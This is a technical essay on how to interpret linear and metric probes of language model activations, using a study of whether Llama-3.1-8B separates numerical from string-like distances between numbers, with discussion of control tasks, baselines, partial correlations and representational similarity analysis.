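In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang created a control task by giving each word a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A linear probe and a probe with one hidden layer were almost equally accurate on the real task, at 97.2% and 97.3%. On the control task, the linear probe reached 71.2% and the other probe 92.8%. Selectivity, the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task, was therefore 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 points for the other.

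The obvious adaptation to distances, giving every pair a random distance, is useless as a control because nothing about one pair would help with another. Every probe would score about zero on new pairs, however much it could memorise. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) has a control with a similar weakness. A probe that predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions reached 87.98% accuracy, while one trained on random labels did no better than chance. The paper takes this as a sign that the first probe reads out information rather than computing the answer itself. But training on random labels gives a probe no information about the real answers, so it would score at chance whatever it could compute.

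A better control shuffles the numbers once and uses the same assignment for training and testing. If 200 becomes 731 and 300 becomes 12, the target for the prompt containing 200 and 300 is the Log-Linear distance between 731 and 12, which is .98. Each number still has a typical distance from the others that a probe can memorise, but there is no reason to expect the model to compute these comparisons.

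The shuffled table contains the same distances in a different order, so its additive part still has 4/9 of the variance. An affine probe can therefore reach a correlation of at most about .667 on the control task. With 9,500 training pairs and no penalty, an additive fit would reach roughly .58, because it must estimate about 2,000 typical distances from noisy data. The real and control scores should come from the same range of numbers, preferably 0 to 999, because shuffling spreads the values of 0 to 499 over the full range.

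This differs from the Mantel test, which also shuffles items but does not refit the probe. A refitted probe can memorise the shuffled values, so its score shows how much correlation memorisation can produce.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object to control tasks in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. The best solution to the original control task is a lookup table that returns each word's label from the training data, so choosing probes for their selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, because they consider it part of knowing a language. They also reject the distinction between a probe that extracts information and one that learns the task.

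Their alternative keeps the real task and changes the representation. They compare a word's activation in context with a vector that depends only on the word itself, and call the extra information in the activation the gain. For parts of speech, a multilingual version of BERT had a positive gain over fastText, a set of fixed word vectors, in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations, where context matters more, the gain was positive in all eleven but never more than about 12%.

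This is a good idea for distances, except that the fixed representation would be the identities of the two numbers. A powerful enough probe can compute the distance from those identities, so the gain would be zero no matter how well the model compared the numbers.

The best reply to the objection is that a representation can make information easier to extract without containing more of it, as Pimentel and colleagues themselves acknowledge. They point out that nobody had properly defined ease of extraction, and they leave that to others. For distances, an affine probe gives the term a reasonably precise meaning. An affine probe can explain at most 4/9 of the variance in Log-Linear distance from the identities of the numbers, but it explains 84% from the activation at layer 25. The difference measures how much of the comparison the model has already done.

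The objection to penalising memorisation is also weaker here. A probe that learns each number's typical distance has learned something true, but it can use this without comparing the two numbers, so it makes sense to subtract the correlation it can achieve.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan identify a different problem with control tasks, which is that the score depends on the representation as well as the probe. When they moved a linear probe from the trained GPT-2 to the random one, its accuracy on the control task fell from 48.8% to 35.8%. The control score therefore also reflects how easily each word can be identified from the activations. Hewitt and Liang similarly suggest that the second layer of ELMo, an older language model, may have been more selective than the first because individual words were harder to identify from it, although the first layer was slightly better for parts of speech.

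This makes selectivity an awkward way to rank layers, but for number pairs, the control score alone indicates how well each layer's activation at the colon identifies the two numbers. If the real score stayed high in later layers while the control score fell, the model would probably be keeping the result of a comparison and discarding the numbers.

### Choosing baselines

Some recent papers require probes to beat a baseline. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), probes for moral content must beat a classifier that uses only word frequencies by at least 10 percentage points. A baseline for distances can also use the input alone, but it must be additive, because a more flexible one could calculate the distance exactly and no probe could beat it.

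*Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) uses a random baseline that pairs each prompt's target with the activation from another prompt. With number pairs, this would destroy the typical distances as well as the comparisons, making the baseline far too easy to beat. Shuffling the numbers preserves the typical distances.

Marjieh and colleagues report none of the four baselines below. The first three cannot score much above .667 on Log-Linear distance, so a probe at .917 would score higher than all three. The fourth has no known upper limit, and its result could change the interpretation of the number experiment the most.

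| Baseline | How to build it | Highest likely correlation | What beating it shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-hot additive fit | Fit one value for each number in each position, without using the model | .667 | The score needs more than a memorised value for each number |
| Input embeddings | Fit an affine probe to the embeddings of the two numbers, placed side by side, and test it on unseen numbers | .667 | The score needs more than general rules about single numbers, such as "small numbers are far from everything" |
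| Shuffled items | Shuffle the numbers in the table of distances and refit the probe to the real activations | About .667 | The activations favour the real distances over arbitrary ones with the same distribution |
| Random weights | Keep the embeddings, randomise the layers and refit the probe | Unknown | The trained layers contribute something that random mixing of the embeddings does not |

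## Telling apart two distances that are themselves correlated

Marjieh and colleagues call the model's representation of numbers entangled and write that string similarities "still bleed into the representation". Part of their evidence is that the integer probe correlates with string distance at .393 and the string probe correlates with integer distance at .527, while the two true distances correlate with each other at only .266.

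The inference assumes that if the model represented the two distances separately, a probe for one would correlate with the other only as much as the two distances correlate with each other. This holds only for a perfect probe, and the correlations that Marjieh and colleagues report are enough to estimate how much difference an imperfect probe makes.

### Holding one distance fixed

Partial correlation measures how closely two quantities are related beyond what a third can explain. Let p be a probe's outputs, A its target distance and B the other distance. The partial correlation of p and B, holding A fixed, is

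r(p, B | A) = [r(p, B) − r(p, A) · r(A, B)] / √[(1 − r(p, A)²)(1 − r(A, B)²)]

This equals the ordinary correlation between the remainders of p and B after subtracting the best straight-line prediction from A. For the integer probe and Levenshtein distance it is

(.393 − .917 × .266) / √[(1 − .917²)(1 − .266²)] = .149 / .385 = .39

and for the string probe and Log-Linear distance it is

(.527 − .650 × .266) / √[(1 − .650²)(1 − .266²)] = .354 / .733 = .48

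Neither value is close to zero, which seems to support Marjieh and colleagues. The same formula also shows that the overlap between the two distances doesn't fully explain why each probe tracks its own target. The integer probe's correlation with Log-Linear distance is .92 when Levenshtein distance is fixed, and the string probe's correlation with Levenshtein distance is .62 when Log-Linear distance is fixed.

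Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, applied partial correlations to probes for facts about people and places in four models, including Llama-3.1-8B. A probe for population mostly tracked population (partial correlation above .7 with area held fixed), but a probe for area also partly tracked population (above .4 with area held fixed). Some probes correlated more strongly with the wrong attribute than the two attributes correlate in the real world, and the researchers concluded that models amplify such relationships.

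Partial correlation removes only the linear part of the overlap between two distances. *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure*, a 2021 paper on sentence structure in language models, instead fits a flexible curve to the unwanted variable and subtracts that curve. The same method would work for Log-Linear distance. Levenshtein distance has only four values, so it is simpler to calculate the correlation separately among the pairs at each value.

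A curve would not fix the larger problem, which is that zero is the wrong value to expect.

### What least squares produces by itself

Suppose that some affine function of the activation returns B exactly, and that we fit a probe for A by least squares. Let R be the correlation between A and the probe's outputs p, and let ρ be the correlation between A and B.

Least squares leaves errors, A − p, that are uncorrelated with every entry of the activation. If an entry still correlated with the errors, changing its weight would reduce them further. Two things follow:

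- B is a weighted sum of the entries plus a constant, so the errors are uncorrelated with B too. The covariance of p with B therefore equals the covariance of A with B.
- The outputs p are also a weighted sum of the entries, so the errors are uncorrelated with p. This makes the standard deviation of p equal to R times the standard deviation of A.

A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations. Replacing A with p leaves the covariance with B unchanged but shrinks one standard deviation by a factor of R, so

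r(p, B) = ρ / R

The part of A that an imperfect probe misses is uncorrelated with B, so the probe's output correlates more strongly with B than A does. In an extreme case, the activation might contain Log-Linear distance and nothing about strings. The best string probe would then be a rescaled copy of Log-Linear distance. As the formula predicts, its correlation would be .266 with string distance and 1 with Log-Linear distance.

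Statisticians call this ratio a structure coefficient. *Investigating bias in squared regression structure coefficients* gives it as a predictor's correlation with the outcome divided by the correlation between the outcome and the regression's predictions.

For the string probe, ρ/R is .266/.650 = .41. For the integer probe it is .266/.917 = .29. Putting these values into the partial-correlation formula gives the partial correlations that least squares would produce by itself:

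| Probe | Correlation with the other distance | Expected from least squares | Same, with its own target fixed | Expected from least squares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integer | .393 | .29 | .39 | .12 |
| String | .527 | .41 | .48 | .32 |

Least squares accounts for about half of the string probe's excess over .266 but only about a fifth of the integer probe's. It would also produce some of the amplification that Takagi and colleagues describe. The formula does not apply exactly to their results, because they applied each probe to prompts that asked about the other attribute.

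### Why the benchmark is approximate

The errors are uncorrelated with the activation entries only on the pairs used for fitting. The test pairs come from only the lower half of the training range, so 20% of them have both numbers in the same block of one hundred, such as 300 to 399, compared with about 10% of the training pairs. Training with Adam may also have stopped short of the least-squares solution. Overfitting can't explain the excess, since noise in the weights would usually weaken a probe's correlation with both distances.

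Neither distance is perfectly decodable, either. Without that assumption, the formula becomes

r(p, B) = (ρ − c) / R

where c is the covariance between the errors of the two probes, with both distances scaled to a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are unrelated, c is zero and the benchmark still holds. The integer probe's figures imply that c is −.09, and the string probe's figures imply −.08. Exact least squares would give the same value twice, so the algebra seems to work reasonably well here despite the change of range.

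A negative c means that the probes tend to err in opposite directions. For example, 45 and 245 are one edit apart, but their Log-Linear distance is .82. If the string probe's output is too high for such pairs and the integer probe's is too low, the outputs differ by less than the actual distances do. Blending would produce these errors, but so would a string probe that detects some kinds of string similarity better than others.

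To see how, take a readout that reports only whether two numbers lie in the same block of one hundred. For three-digit numbers, this means that they share a first digit, which makes them closer both as strings and as quantities. On the 250,000 test pairs, such a readout would score as follows:

| Correlation | Same-hundred readout | String probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With Levenshtein distance | .62 | .650 |
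| With Log-Linear distance | .53 | .527 |
| With Log-Linear distance, Levenshtein fixed | .48 | .48 |

The match shows that a readout with no blending can produce the string probe's correlations, though it doesn't prove that the string probe works this way. This explanation is plausible if the model stores numbers digit by digit. Anyone with the probe's outputs could check it by comparing the average output for pairs that share only a first digit, only a middle digit or only a last digit.

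The faint lines in the integer probe's grid are harder to explain by first digits alone. They run parallel to the diagonal, as they would if the probe gave lower distances to pairs like 212 and 312, which share their last two digits, so the activation probably contains some information about those digits. But a least-squares fit will use any information that helps predict Log-Linear distance, so the lines don't show that the model itself mixed the digit information with that distance.

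### Can it be a single blend?

In the strongest version of entanglement, the model would have one blended similarity and no separate access to either distance. A quantity that correlates at .917 with Log-Linear distance can correlate with Levenshtein distance at most

.917 × .266 + √[(1 − .917²)(1 − .266²)] = .63

The string probe reached .650, so the two probes can't be reading the same quantity. The margin is narrow, but the correlation of .667 between their outputs supports the same conclusion.

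However, the second quantity could be an additive readout rather than a comparison. The integer probe could combine this readout, which is useful for Log-Linear distance and nearly useless for Levenshtein distance, with one blended comparison. The rating that the model is about to give is an obvious candidate for the blend. One could test whether the probes share a single blended comparison, without new model runs, by removing the additive part of both probes' outputs and correlating what remains. If they do, the correlation should be close to 1.

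### Pairs on which the distances don't overlap

The most direct solution is to train and test on pairs for which ρ is about zero. Pairs of three-digit numbers with different first digits meet this condition with little further selection. Their Levenshtein distance depends mainly on whether the last two digits match, which is almost unrelated to the ratio of the two numbers. For example, 412 is one edit from 612 and two edits from 613, while the Log-Linear distances are .327 and .328.

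On these pairs, ρ/R is also about zero. If the integer probe's outputs no longer track Levenshtein distance, and the string probe still predicts its own target, the model represents the two distances in a form that an affine probe can separate. The original traces would then have come from the correlation between the targets. If the integer probe still gives 412 and 612 a clearly lower distance than 412 and 613, string similarity is mixed into the numerical signal in a way no affine probe can undo. If the string probe fails altogether, its original score probably came from first digits.

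An overlap of .266 is small, but it may still call for this precaution. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, varied the correlation between concepts such as positive sentiment and scientific subject matter in the data used to train probes. The probes' scores held steady up to a correlation of about .5. But those concepts were easy to decode, and a probe has more room to borrow information from a correlated concept when its target is hard to decode. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that even for an easy target, whose own features allow perfect accuracy, a classifier trained to maximise its margin can put weight on a correlated feature.

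### Regressing out the other distance

A researcher who wants to keep all the pairs can change the target instead. They can predict Levenshtein distance from Log-Linear distance, subtract the prediction, and train a probe on the remainder, then repeat the process with the distances swapped. If both new probes predict held-out remainders, the activation contains information specific to each distance. If only the numerical probe does, the original string probe relied on what the two distances share.

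To check that the correction worked, we can test whether even a flexible curve fitted to Log-Linear distance can predict the Levenshtein remainder. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse*, a brain-imaging study, uses a similar check to compare regression with rebalancing the sample, testing after each whether the unwanted variables still predict the outcome.

*Beyond Decodability* (2026) reverses the regression. It predicts the activations from several features at once, then drops each feature and measures how much worse the prediction gets. For number pairs, the features would be the identity of each number and the two distances. If dropping Levenshtein distance makes the prediction no worse, the activations show no sign of it beyond what the other features explain, even if a probe can decode it. This design also handles more than two overlapping distances,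 unlike the partial correlations of Takagi and colleagues.

### The angle between the probes

The ordinary cosine between the two probes' weight vectors is a poor measure of whether the model represents the two distances in the same place. Tsatsos found that such cosines ranged from .63 to .99 across different splits of the same data, because a few entries with very large values dominated them.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, weight the cosine by the covariance Σ of the activations:

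cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √[(w₁ᵀΣw₁)(w₂ᵀΣw₂)]

Each probe was trained on one kind of truth, such as empirical or ethical truth, and tested on the other kinds. The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well the probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' outputs, so for the number experiment it is already known to be .667, an angle of 48°. Because the two distances are themselves correlated, perfect probes of separate representations would have a weighted cosine of .266, or 75°, rather than being at right angles. For probes as inaccurate as these, with unrelated errors, it would be .266/(.917 × .650) = .45, or 63°. The measured angle is smaller than that, which is the same excess as before, expressed as an angle.

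A probe's weight vector gives the direction for reading a distance from the activations, which may differ from the direction in which the activations change as that distance changes. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the first direction a filter and the second a pattern. A filter for numerical distance may include weights that serve only to cancel out string distance. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports a median cosine of .30 between the two directions for probes on LLaMA 3.1 8B.

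Multiplying a probe's weights by Σ, the covariance matrix of its inputs, gives the probe's pattern. The patterns for the two distances should be computed on a set of pairs where the correlation between the distances, ρ, is near zero, since otherwise each pattern picks up part of the other. Perpendicular patterns would then suggest that the model writes the two distances along separate directions. Nearly parallel patterns would mean that it writes them largely along the same direction, though a probe might still separate them using smaller differences.

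### The same probes under int( ) and str( )

Applying the original probes to the int( ) and str( ) prompts without refitting them would show whether the wording changes the activations as well as the ratings. The added text may shift every probe output by a constant, so the useful measures are the correlations and the slopes (how much the output rises per unit of true distance).

| Result | Likely meaning |
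| --- | --- |
| The ratings change but the probes' slopes and correlations do not | The model represents both distances under either wording and weighs them differently when it forms the rating |
| The string probe's slope is steeper under str( ), and the integer probe's is steeper under int( ) | The wording changes how strongly the model represents each distance by layer 25 |
| Both probes become more string-like under str( ) and more numerical under int( ) | Both probes read a blend, possibly the coming rating |
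| Both probes do badly, but new probes fitted to each wording do well | The model represents the distances along different directions for each wording |

A small trace of the wrong distance would not be surprising under either wording. When Takagi and colleagues changed their prompts from a bare name to a question about a specific attribute, the average correlation between Llama-3.1-8B's probes and their own attributes rose from .736 to .818. The average correlation with other attributes also rose slightly, from .206 to .251.

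## Whether the readout describes the geometry of the activations

The maps that Marjieh and colleagues drew from their probes' outputs suggest that Llama-3.1-8B stores numbers in a space with the same layout, but a pair readout can't test that claim. A score well above the additive baseline is evidence that the model has computed something close to the distance between the two numbers in a prompt. A model could compute that distance without storing numbers in such a space, or store them that way without computing the distance.

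### A register machine and a line machine

The register machine is a hypothetical machine that represents each number by its own direction, at right angles to all the others. The activations for any two numbers are the same distance apart, so 200 is as far from 201 as from 900. When a prompt contains two numbers, x and y, the machine looks up their difference in a table and writes |x − y| into one entry of the last activation.

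The line machine stores each number x at position x along a single direction. Given two numbers, it only copies both positions to the last token, along separate directions.

| Method | Register machine | Line machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Affine probe for \|x − y\| on the last activation | 1 | 0 |
| Plain distance between two single-number activations | undefined, as all distances are equal | 1 |

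The affine probe fails completely on the line machine. It can compute only a weighted sum of x and y, and neither is correlated with |x − y|, because very small and very large numbers are equally far from the average number. The probe is perfect on the register machine. An MDS map of the probe's outputs there would show the numbers in order along a straight line, although the machine's activations contain no such line.

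Real models can resemble both machines at different depths. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two two-digit numbers. By layer 13, the activation at each number encodes that number's size along one direction, even though the activations as a whole follow a curve. An attention head in layer 14 then copies the first number's size to the position of the second, along a direction nearly perpendicular to the one that holds the second number's size, so at this point the model looks like the line machine. Units in the MLPs of layers 14 and 15 then compare the two numbers. Some of the layer 14 units do this only within a limited range, and units in layer 15 combine the results.

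A linear classifier can identify the larger of two numbers x and y before the MLP of layer 14 runs, because it needs only the sign of x − y. A probe for |x − y| should do badly at that point but could improve after the MLP. An improvement within one layer would be good evidence of a comparison, but recording the stream once per layer, as is usual, would not show it. Hindupur and colleagues did not probe for distances, and a similarity prompt may work differently.

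### A map is not a subspace

The output of a single affine probe depends only on an activation's position along one direction, w. The probe therefore cannot identify a plane in activation space, and a two-dimensional map of its outputs cannot depict one.

Each point on the map represents one number, whereas each activation in the experiment comes from a pair of numbers, so the points aren't activations. The experiment has no activation for 200 alone to compare with the point labelled 200. To find out how the model arranges the numbers, a researcher needs a separate activation for each number and a way to measure distances between them.

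### Metric probes

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, introduced a probe that does this for the words of a sentence. Their target was distance in a parse tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "dogs chase cats", both nouns depend on the verb, so each is one link from "chase" and they are two links from each other. The predicted distance between two words with activations h₁ and h₂ is

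(h₁ − h₂)ᵀBᵀB(h₁ − h₂)

The probe computes the distance between activations h₁ and h₂ as the squared length of B(h₁ − h₂). Training adjusts only the matrix B, which has one column for each entry of the activation and as many rows as the researcher chooses. Hewitt and Manning fitted B by minimising the absolute error over all pairs of words in each sentence, divided by the square of the sentence's length so that long sentences did not dominate.

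Squared distance is well suited to trees. If "chase" is at (0, 0), "dogs" at (1, 0) and "cats" at (0, 1), the squared distance between the nouns is 2, which matches the two links between them in the tree, while the plain distance is 1.41. Squared distances fit any tree exactly if each link has its own perpendicular direction, whereas plain distances can't fit even a verb with three dependents. This may be part of the reason Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better, which they left unexplained. For numbers on a straight line, plain distance would be the better choice.

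A metric probe guarantees several properties that a pair readout lacks. Its squared distances are never negative, are the same in both directions and are zero between an activation and itself. Their square roots also obey the triangle inequality, though the squared distances may not. Finding these properties in a metric probe's output is therefore no evidence about the model. However, two different activations can be at distance zero if B ignores everything that distinguishes them.

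Multiplying out the formula shows where the comparison happens:

‖Bh₁‖² + ‖Bh₂‖² − 2(Bh₁)·(Bh₂)

The first two terms are additive. The last term multiplies the two items' activations together, which no affine probe can do. A metric probe can therefore score perfectly on the line machine, even though that machine never compares anything.

The rows of B span a subspace. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) calls it the syntactic subspace and studies the transformed vectors Bh as well as the distances between them. Marjieh and colleagues' word "subspace" would fit this kind of result.

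### What metric probes have found

Hewitt and Manning tested the language models BERT and ELMo on newspaper sentences. They joined each sentence's words into the tree with the smallest total predicted distance, then counted the correct links. They also calculated the Spearman correlation between predicted and true distances.

| Representation | Correct links | Spearman correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
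| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | .86 |
| ELMo's word vectors after an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8% | .73 |
| Each word linked to the next, with no model | 48.9% | .58 |
| ELMo's word vectors alone | 26.8% | .44 |

The correlation of .86 is less impressive given that an untrained layer reaches .73. Linked words are often neighbours in English, so a network that only mixes neighbouring words already captures much of the information about distance. The gap between the trained and untrained layers in correct links is more convincing. Adding rows to B beyond 64 or 128 brought no improvement, so the relevant subspace seems to have far fewer dimensions than BERT-large's 1,024.

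A probe that measures distances well isn't necessarily the best way to extract a tree. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) compares Hewitt and Manning's probe with a parser that has the same parameterization but a different training objective, and the parser recovers more links. Hewitt and Manning had expected stronger methods to do better. Their probe tests the stricter claim that a single linear map gives the right distance for every pair of words.

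More recent work shows that the probe's distances also depend on things other than the tree, which a single overall correlation does not reveal. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy separately for 42 grammatical relations and found that the probe recovered some far better than others. Three properties explained 74% of the variation in accuracy: how many words typically separate the linked pair, how much that separation varies, and how diverse the governing words are. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) finds that probe distances can differ between types of clause even when the distance in the target tree is the same.

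*Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* extends the method to relations that a prompt has just described, such as "*x* is greater than *z*". (The H-probes of Dawes and colleagues are similar.) The prompt gives the descriptions in random order, then lists the items in a fixed order, and the probe reads the items from that list. Unlike parse trees in English, these structures can't be guessed from which words are neighbours. The probe's distances reached a Spearman correlation of about .80 in the middle layers of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and about zero in a randomly initialised copy. About 32 rows were enough for most of the score. Performance fell noticeably on items whose names were absent from training, which suggests that the probe partly relied on particular names.

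In all these studies, the items share a prompt, so the activation at one item can contain information about another. The model may have done some of the comparison before the probe reads the activations. Putting each number in its own prompt removes this possibility.

It also leaves very little data. A 64-row probe for Llama-3.1-8B would have 262,144 weights, but the numbers from 0 to 999 provide only 1,000 activations. Because the activations have 4,096 dimensions, B can normally place those 1,000 points in any arrangement, so it could put the register machine's numbers in perfect order or any other order. Only a test on numbers absent from training can show whether the arrangement was already in the activations.

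### Comparing distances without training

Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, avoids the problem because it involves no training. The researcher computes the cosine or Euclidean distance between every pair of activations and correlates these distances with the target distances. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* also uses the method to compare eight models, and finds that the distances between number embeddings agree more closely across models than those for random tokens.

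In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) applied the method to 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each number appeared in five sentences, such as "The number 20 is a quantity", and Cacioli averaged the five activations. In the later half of the layers, the cosine distances had a Spearman correlation of .93 to .96 with |log x − log y|, but only .51 to .69 with |x − y|. Log-Linear distance has the same correlations as |log x − log y| because it ranks the pairs in the same order.

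This is better evidence of a logarithmic number space than anything in the pair readout, because no training pushed the distances towards the target. A trained probe is useless on so few numbers. The one Cacioli fitted to the 26 activations predicted log x perfectly at every layer.

However, the choice of numbers limits the result. Of the 17 numbers from 10 upwards, 16 end in zero, so the table could hardly reveal a code for the last digit. Cacioli did check the number of digits, which explained 8% to 15% of the variation in the distances, compared with 55% to 63% for logarithmic size. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) also tests the effect of digit count, comparing the activations with five target tables. One table adds a fixed amount to the logarithmic distance whenever two numbers have different numbers of digits. The paper reports that the activations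 are further apart where the number of digits changes, as between 99 and 100, than the sizes of the numbers alone would suggest.

A poor score is harder to interpret, because cosine similarity depends on the whole activation and the property of interest may be a small part of it. Sun, Lu and colleagues (*When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, 2026) gave three models conversations with 30 invented personas and tried to identify the persona from the activation just before each reply. A linear probe did much better than looking for the most similar activations by cosine. The table gives the AUROC of each method.

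| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe | .97 | .73 | .80 |
| Cosine, whole activation | .77 | .56 | .57 |
| Cosine, 10 dimensions taken from the probe | .91 | .66 | .71 |
| Cosine, 10 dimensions with the most variation | .75 | .52 | .54 |

The last two rows show why. Ten well-chosen dimensions recover much of the difference, but the ten dimensions in which the activations vary most do not, so most of the variation has little to do with the persona. The gap was much smaller when Sun and colleagues repeated the test on the sentiment of single sentences, and restricting the cosine to the probe's dimensions did not consistently help.

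The logarithmic pattern for numbers is strong enough to show up in raw distances between activations. If string similarity occupies a small subspace, representational similarity analysis could miss it.

### Digits and waves

Several studies have probed single-number activations directly for digit information and found it. Levy and Geva's probes recovered every digit in 91% of cases for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral 7B. Each probe has two outputs, trained to match the point on a circle that represents the digit, and the angle of the output gives the predicted digit. Levy and Geva tested the probes on 200 numbers held out from training and averaged the results over all but the first few layers.

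They repeated this with the numbers written in other bases. The probes reached 67% and 72% in base 5 but stayed below 20% in most of the others. A probe powerful enough to learn any labelling would have done equally well in every base, so the advantage of base 10 must come from the models. This is more surprising in Llama, which receives each number up to 999 as one token, than in Mistral, which receives the digits separately.

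Llama 3 8B's mistakes also suggest that it represents numbers digit by digit. When Levy and Geva asked it to add several numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had just one wrong digit, often not the last. A model that added imprecise quantities would be more likely to be off by a small amount. Levy and Geva don't claim that the digit code is the only one, and a logarithmic code could exist alongside it.

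Other researchers describe the activations in terms of waves. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) models the activation for a number a as a linear map applied to

[a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …]

with one cosine and one sine for each period T in 2, 5, 10 and 100. The straight term and the circles together trace a helix. The period-10 wave returns to the same place every ten numbers, so it gives the last digit, and the waves of period 2 and 5 add detail about that digit. The period-100 wave turns by 36° with every ten, just like a circle for the tens digit, but also moves slightly with the units. To a large extent, then, the waves and the digit circles describe the same structure.

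Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) caution in *Convergent Evolution* that a periodic pattern in number embeddings does not guarantee that a linear probe can read the corresponding digit. They treated the embeddings of 0 to 999 as a signal and measured its strength at each period. Peaks at 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every model they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in a text collection. They then trained several small models on the same data and used a linear probe to predict the last digit. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the transformer scored 85, while an LSTM, an older kind of network, stayed at chance despite having a stronger period-10 peak. The LSTM's embeddings varied so much among numbers with the same last digit that the groups overlapped. Established language models had near-perfect probe scores for periods 2, 5 and 10.

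Waves also appear for quantities that depend on two numbers. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) gives a Llama model sums such as "12+30=" and fits probes to the last token. From about layer 15, the activation contains periodic functions of the answer, with periods including 2, 5, 10 and 20. The model has combined the two numbers but spread the result over many directions.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) call a circle of this kind an irreducible feature, meaning that no rotation splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. A single affine probe projects the circle onto a line, so points on opposite sides of the circle can give the same output. Distinguishing every point on the circle requires two probes.

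### One code, two distances

Suppose the activation for a single number x encodes log x along one direction and the digits of x on separate circles. A metric probe returns a numerical distance if it keeps only that direction and a string-like distance if it keeps only the circles, so the same activation supports both distances without blending them.

The string-like distance would differ from Levenshtein distance, which treats every substitution alike. On a single circle, neighbouring digits are close together. Adding the waves of period 5 and 2 with equal weight evens this out considerably, as the squared distances show:

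| Steps between the digits around the circle | Period 10 alone | Periods 10, 5 and 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 10.2 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 8.0 |

With all three waves, any two different digits are clearly separated, so the distance behaves roughly like a count of mismatched digits.

A pair readout needs one more step, because the model itself has to do the comparing. For digits, attention could do most of the work. When a query from one number meets a key from the other, the model multiplies matching entries and adds the products. For two points on a circle at angles θ and φ, this gives

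cos θ cos φ + sin θ sin φ = cos(θ − φ)

which is largest when the digits are the same. For size, MLP units could compute the absolute difference of the logarithms. The last token might then hold a digit match and a numerical distance along different directions, ready for two affine probes. This is only a hypothesis about Llama-3.1-8B, but it requires nothing beyond codes that researchers have already found and operations that every transformer performs.

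Comparing 12 with 112 and 121 can test whether the string probe measures edit distance or reads digits by their place in the number. 112 and 121 are each one insertion away from 12, and their Log-Linear distances from it are nearly equal, at .893 and .901. But 12 has the same tens and units digits as 112 and matches 121 in neither place. If the probe gives a clearly lower distance for 12 and 112 than for 12 and 121, and the same holds for other pairs built this way, it is reading digits by place and only approximating edit distance.

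## Whether the model uses the distance the probe reads

Llama-3.1-8B may not use the quantity that the two probes read at layer 25 to produce a rating. The quantity may also be the rating itself. The probes read the activation at the colon of "Rating:", when only seven of the model's 32 layers remain. An affine probe could turn a similarity rating into a predicted distance by reversing its sign and adding a constant.

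### The coming answer

The model can compute its rating after the colon. Its tokenizer splits 0.85 into "0", "." and "85", and the model may write a space first, so nearly all ratings begin with the same tokens. The digits that distinguish ratings come later, and the model can still attend to both numbers when it predicts them. The residual stream at the colon may hold an early version of the rating for later positions to use, but the architecture doesn't guarantee this.

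One check is to measure how much of the variance in distance the probe explains beyond the model's own ratings. If the ratings explained 76% of that variance, as Li and colleagues found for this model, they would leave 24% unexplained. The integer probe explains 84% by itself, so it would have to account for at least 8 of those 24 percentage points. This is only an illustration, because Li and colleagues used different numbers and a different formula. Marjieh and colleagues collected both the ratings and the probe outputs, so the real calculation needs no new model runs.

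Those extra points would not prove that the probe reads a distance. A printed rating such as 0.8 is rounded, and the activation may contain a finer version. The probe can also add each number's typical distance to the rating. A fairer test uses the model's expected rating, the average of all possible ratings weighted by their probabilities. The researcher predicts the distance from a flexible curve in that rating plus one free value for each number in each position, then checks whether the probe predicts the part of the distance that this misses.

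A researcher can also compare layers by training one probe for the distance and another for the model's rating at every layer. If the distance becomes readable several layers before the rating, the early distance probe isn't reading the rating. The two targets are so similar that the probes may have nearly the same accuracy at each layer. In that case, it is better to train each probe on the part of its target that the other target doesn't predict.

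Asking the model how different the same two numbers are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different), separates the two explanations more clearly, because the ratings reverse while the distances stay the same. If the original probe, without refitting, still gives higher outputs to more distant pairs, it reads something like a distance. If its outputs reverse, it reads the answer the model is about to give.

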